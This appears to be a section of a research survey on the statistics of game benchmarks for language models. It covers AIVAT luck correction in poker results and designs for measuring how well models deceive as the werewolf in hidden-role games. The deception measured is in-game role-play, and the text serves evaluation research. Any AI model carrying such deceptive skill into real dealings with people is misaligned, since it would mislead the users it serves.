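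How many fewer games are needed depends on how accurate the value function is. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card game small enough to solve, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the estimate by 99.8% when an optimal program played itself. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the value function was less accurate, so the reduction was only 75%. Correcting for the random opponent's choices as well raised the standard deviation from 1.44 chips to 1.78.

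A better value function can reduce the number of games needed by more than a factor of ten. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) studied 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language model players, and AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. The "74 times cheaper" figure in the title is for estimating a win rate to within one big blind per hand (100 bb/100), which is far too imprecise to compare good players. The method used to get that figure also produced intervals that missed the true value about 12% of the time after AIVAT, instead of the intended 5%.

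### Value functions fitted to the results

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody chose the value function after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed in May 2026 that AIVAT can fail badly otherwise. They adjusted the value function to make the corrected results of the 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses.

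They next adjusted the value function to push one player's win rate as many standard errors as possible above or below zero. Using the same hands, they could "prove" for every player both that the player had won and had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. In the example with the heart, someone who has already seen the card can pick values that produce the correction they want.

The remedy is to freeze the value function before the evaluation. Kim and Sandholm know of no published study that broke this rule, and they accept the original Pluribus result. Pluribus lost 7.0 ± 8.8 bb/100 in raw chips (± one standard error), but AIVAT reduced the standard error to 2.5 and put the win rate at +4.8 bb/100. Li, Chen and Huang show that the value function can also keep learning during a match, provided that the version used to correct each hand has learned only from earlier hands.

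Honest fitting can also fail when there is little data. In another experiment, Kim and Sandholm trained value functions on 1,000 hands at a time and applied them to other hands. They could correct only for the cards, because Pluribus's strategy isn't public. The correction raised the standard error from 8.8 to 9.9 bb/100. Giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates were uncertain lowered it to 7.5. They report that the weighting reduces the number of hands needed by 43%, but that is relative to the unweighted correction. Compared with no correction, the reduction is about 27%. The weighting can also bias the estimate if the uncertain hands tend to have better or worse results than the others.

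### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to compare language models. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat in the long run. All the models lost. The table shows the results for four of them in bb/100.

| Model | Raw result | AIVAT result | Standard error of AIVAT result |
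|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

In raw chips, GPT-5.4 beat a superhuman program by 29 bb/100 and finished 55 bb/100 ahead of GPT-5.3. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100 against ordinary opponents. After AIVAT adjusts for luck, GPT-5.4 clearly loses to the program and is slightly behind GPT-5.3.

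The 1.8-point gap between these two models has a standard error of 4.8, so their order could easily be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro is behind GPT-5.3 by 3.9 standard errors and behind GPT-5.4 by 3.0. Either gap would be convincing as a planned comparison. A Bonferroni correction for all 105 pairs among the 15 model versions tested requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, so only GPT-5.3's lead over Gemini remains significant.

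*GTO Wizard Benchmark* uses two different measures of error in its main results. Gemini's figure, −30.8 ± 4.5, is given with half the width of a 95% interval, while GPT-5.4's, −17.8 ± 3.7, is given with one standard error. Gemini's figure is therefore the more precise of the two, despite the larger number after the ±. The appendix lists standard errors for every model.

Even with AIVAT, separating models of similar skill is expensive. If GPT-5.3 really is 1.8 bb/100 better than GPT-5.4, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 280,000 hands per model. At the prices Provost and colleagues paid, this would cost around $165,000.

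*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) added newer models to the comparison in May. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 ± 2.8. GPT-5.5's result is the best for any model with an ordinary prompt, but only 0.7 standard errors ahead of GPT-5.3's. When software supplied expert advice for each decision, GPT-5.5's losses fell to 5.7 ± 2.1, an improvement of 2.3 standard errors. The prompt and software may therefore matter more than the choice between two recent models.

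Game Arena's poker ratings include models from autumn 2026, though the ratings come from games between models. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 Elo points. Judging by the published intervals, the gap has a standard error of about 13, so these two models are also too close to separate. Astra's 60-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is about five standard errors.

None of these results isolates bluffing skill. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent, so a model loses nothing by bluffing far too often, as long as it does so with suitable hands. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark misses such mistakes, which a human opponent could exploit. Comparing how well models deceive requires opponents that respond to deception.

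### Changing only the deceiver

A hidden-role version of duplicate play would repeat each game with the same roles, names, speaking order, partner and detectors, and change only the model in the deceiver's seat. Suppose models A and B each play the werewolf in the same 200 set-ups. Both win in 70, both lose in 60, only A wins in 45, and only B wins in 25. A's win rate is higher by (45 − 25)/200, or 10 percentage points.

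The variance of the difference in one set-up is (45 + 25)/200 − 0.10² = 0.34, so the lead has a standard error of √(0.34/200), or 4.1 points. If the researchers ignored the pairing and compared win rates of 57.5% and 47.5%, the standard error would be 5.0 points, and they would need about 45% more games to match the precision of the paired analysis.

The reduction in games depends on how much of the luck comes from the set-up. In Mini-Mafia, matching the opponents, names and speaking order would remove about 14% of the variance, so telling a 60% win rate from a 50% one would take about 330 games instead of 385. The reduction could be larger in *Multicultural Spyfall*, where about half the variance came from the match itself. Some of that half comes from the spy model, however, so matching everything else would reduce the number of games by less than half.

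Pairing has limited benefit because conversations diverge. Once A and B have each said one sentence as the werewolf, the detectors are answering different messages. Reusing the detectors' random seed doesn't help much, because the same random number picks a different word when the preceding text differs. Some models, including the DeepSeek model that *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* used, can give different answers to an identical prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

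Nearly all of the saving in games in Mini-Mafia comes from matching the opponents. Having every deceiver play the same number of games against each model in a fixed panel of detectors would therefore work almost as well as matching every detail. It would also prevent one deceiver from facing easier opponents than another.

The choice of panel can matter more than the pairing. The number of games needed to detect a given gap in log-odds is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the deceivers' typical win rate. In Mini-Mafia, the mafiosi won 49% of games against Mistral 7B and 9% against Grok 3 Mini, so detecting the same gap takes three times as many games against Grok.

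That doesn't make Mistral the better opponent, because detectors that vote almost at random barely separate good liars from bad ones. Researchers could use a pilot study to find detectors that can be beaten but whose votes still depend on what the deceiver says, and limit their claim to detectors of that kind. Open-weight models are safer for a long-running panel, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts.

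### Replaying from a saved position

Researchers can delay the point at which games diverge by starting from the middle of a saved game. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* tested whether the style of a message affects how other players vote. It saved 30 Werewolf games at the start of each day, then replayed the day with one player's messages rewritten in simpler English, richer English or a different tone. Each replay reused the stored messages from before the first rewritten one. The 289 combinations of player and day produced 4,335 replays.

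The study also replayed each day at least twice with no rewriting. Between 14% and 16% of the other players' votes still changed, and without this control, someone might have attributed those changes to the wording. Simpler or richer English changed about 4 percentage points more of the votes than a neutral paraphrase did. The 95% intervals were about ±3 points, and neither effect was significant after correction for multiple tests. The whole experiment cost about $195 in fees, so this is a cheap way to study small effects, but it measures votes on one day and not who wins.

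To compare deceivers, researchers could load the same saved morning, let A take over the werewolf's seat, and then reload it and let B take over. If they use m saved positions and each model plays k replays from each, the variance of A's average lead is

(τ² + 2σ²/k)/m.

Here τ is the standard deviation of A's true lead from one position to another, and σ² is the variance of luck in one replay. Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and σ² is 0.20. Detecting an average lead of 10 points with 80% power then takes about 320 positions with one replay per model, or 40 positions with ten. The second plan needs 400 replays per model instead of 320, but only an eighth as many opening games.

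A drawback is that A has to continue a conversation that another player began. It may inherit a clumsy false claim that it would never have made, or nobody may suspect it because the previous player lied well. The test then measures how well a model maintains a deception rather than how well it starts one. Taking the saved games from several werewolf models would prevent one model from always inheriting its own style of play. Starting later in the game removes more luck, but also more of the decisions that make up deception skill.

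### Correcting for luck in a hidden-role game

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, notes that AIVAT can evaluate any game, not just poker. Its mathematics applies to Werewolf, and parts of it are easy to use. In the proposed extension of Mini-Mafia, a random night kill removes the detective in a third of games. The mafioso's chance of winning is 67% in those games and 30% in the rest, for an average of 42%. The correction subtracts 24 percentage points from the mafioso's result when the detective dies and adds 12 otherwise. These corrections average zero and remove about 12% of the variance.

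In most versions of the game, the werewolves choose whom to kill, and the choice depends partly on skill. Correcting for a deceiver's decisions would require knowing the exact probability of each choice it could make, which the company behind the model may not reveal.

The larger obstacle is speech. A poker program chooses among a few bets with known probabilities, but a language model chooses among too many possible sentences to average over. AIVAT's averaging over private cards also has no practical equivalent. A werewolf doesn't know which villager is the seer, but an ordinary villager would almost never have said exactly what the seer said, so there are hardly any alternative roles to average over.

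Werewolf has no exact value function either. A researcher could train a model on old games to predict the deceivers' chance of winning from who is alive, who has claimed which role and whom the players suspect. The model's errors would not bias a correction for a random event with known probabilities, for the same reason as in poker. But the training games have to be separate from the games in the evaluation. With 96 games per deceiver, a flexible model fitted to the evaluation results could produce almost any ranking.

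AIVAT corrects for luck by subtracting only the difference between the predicted win probability after a random event and the average prediction across that event's possible outcomes. Any advantage the player had already earned stays in the result. Subtracting the predicted win probability itself would remove some of that advantage. For example, if a werewolf lies its way into the village's trust on the first day, its predicted chance of winning rises, and subtracting that rise would count a successful lie as good luck.

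A prediction made before the game starts is safer, because the deceiver can't affect it. The predictor could use the identity of the detectors and the speaking order. If the program assigns these at random, their average effect is the same for every deceiver, and a regression can remove it. In Mini-Mafia, this would save about the same 14% as matching the games, without a matched schedule.

Repeating the final vote could reduce the number of games further. In Mini-Mafia, one villager usually decides the game, and the program records a single vote. It could instead restore the conversation just before the vote, ask the villager to vote ten times, and record the share of votes that favour the mafioso. Suppose the mafioso's chance of winning averages 40% and varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The variance of one game's result would fall from 0.24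 to 0.08, so the experiment would need only a third as many conversations for the same precision. Each extra vote requires only one more reply, rather than a whole game.

But if the villager votes the same way all ten times, the extra nine votes add no information. This may be common, since about 85% of votes in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* stayed the same even when the players repeated the whole day's discussion.
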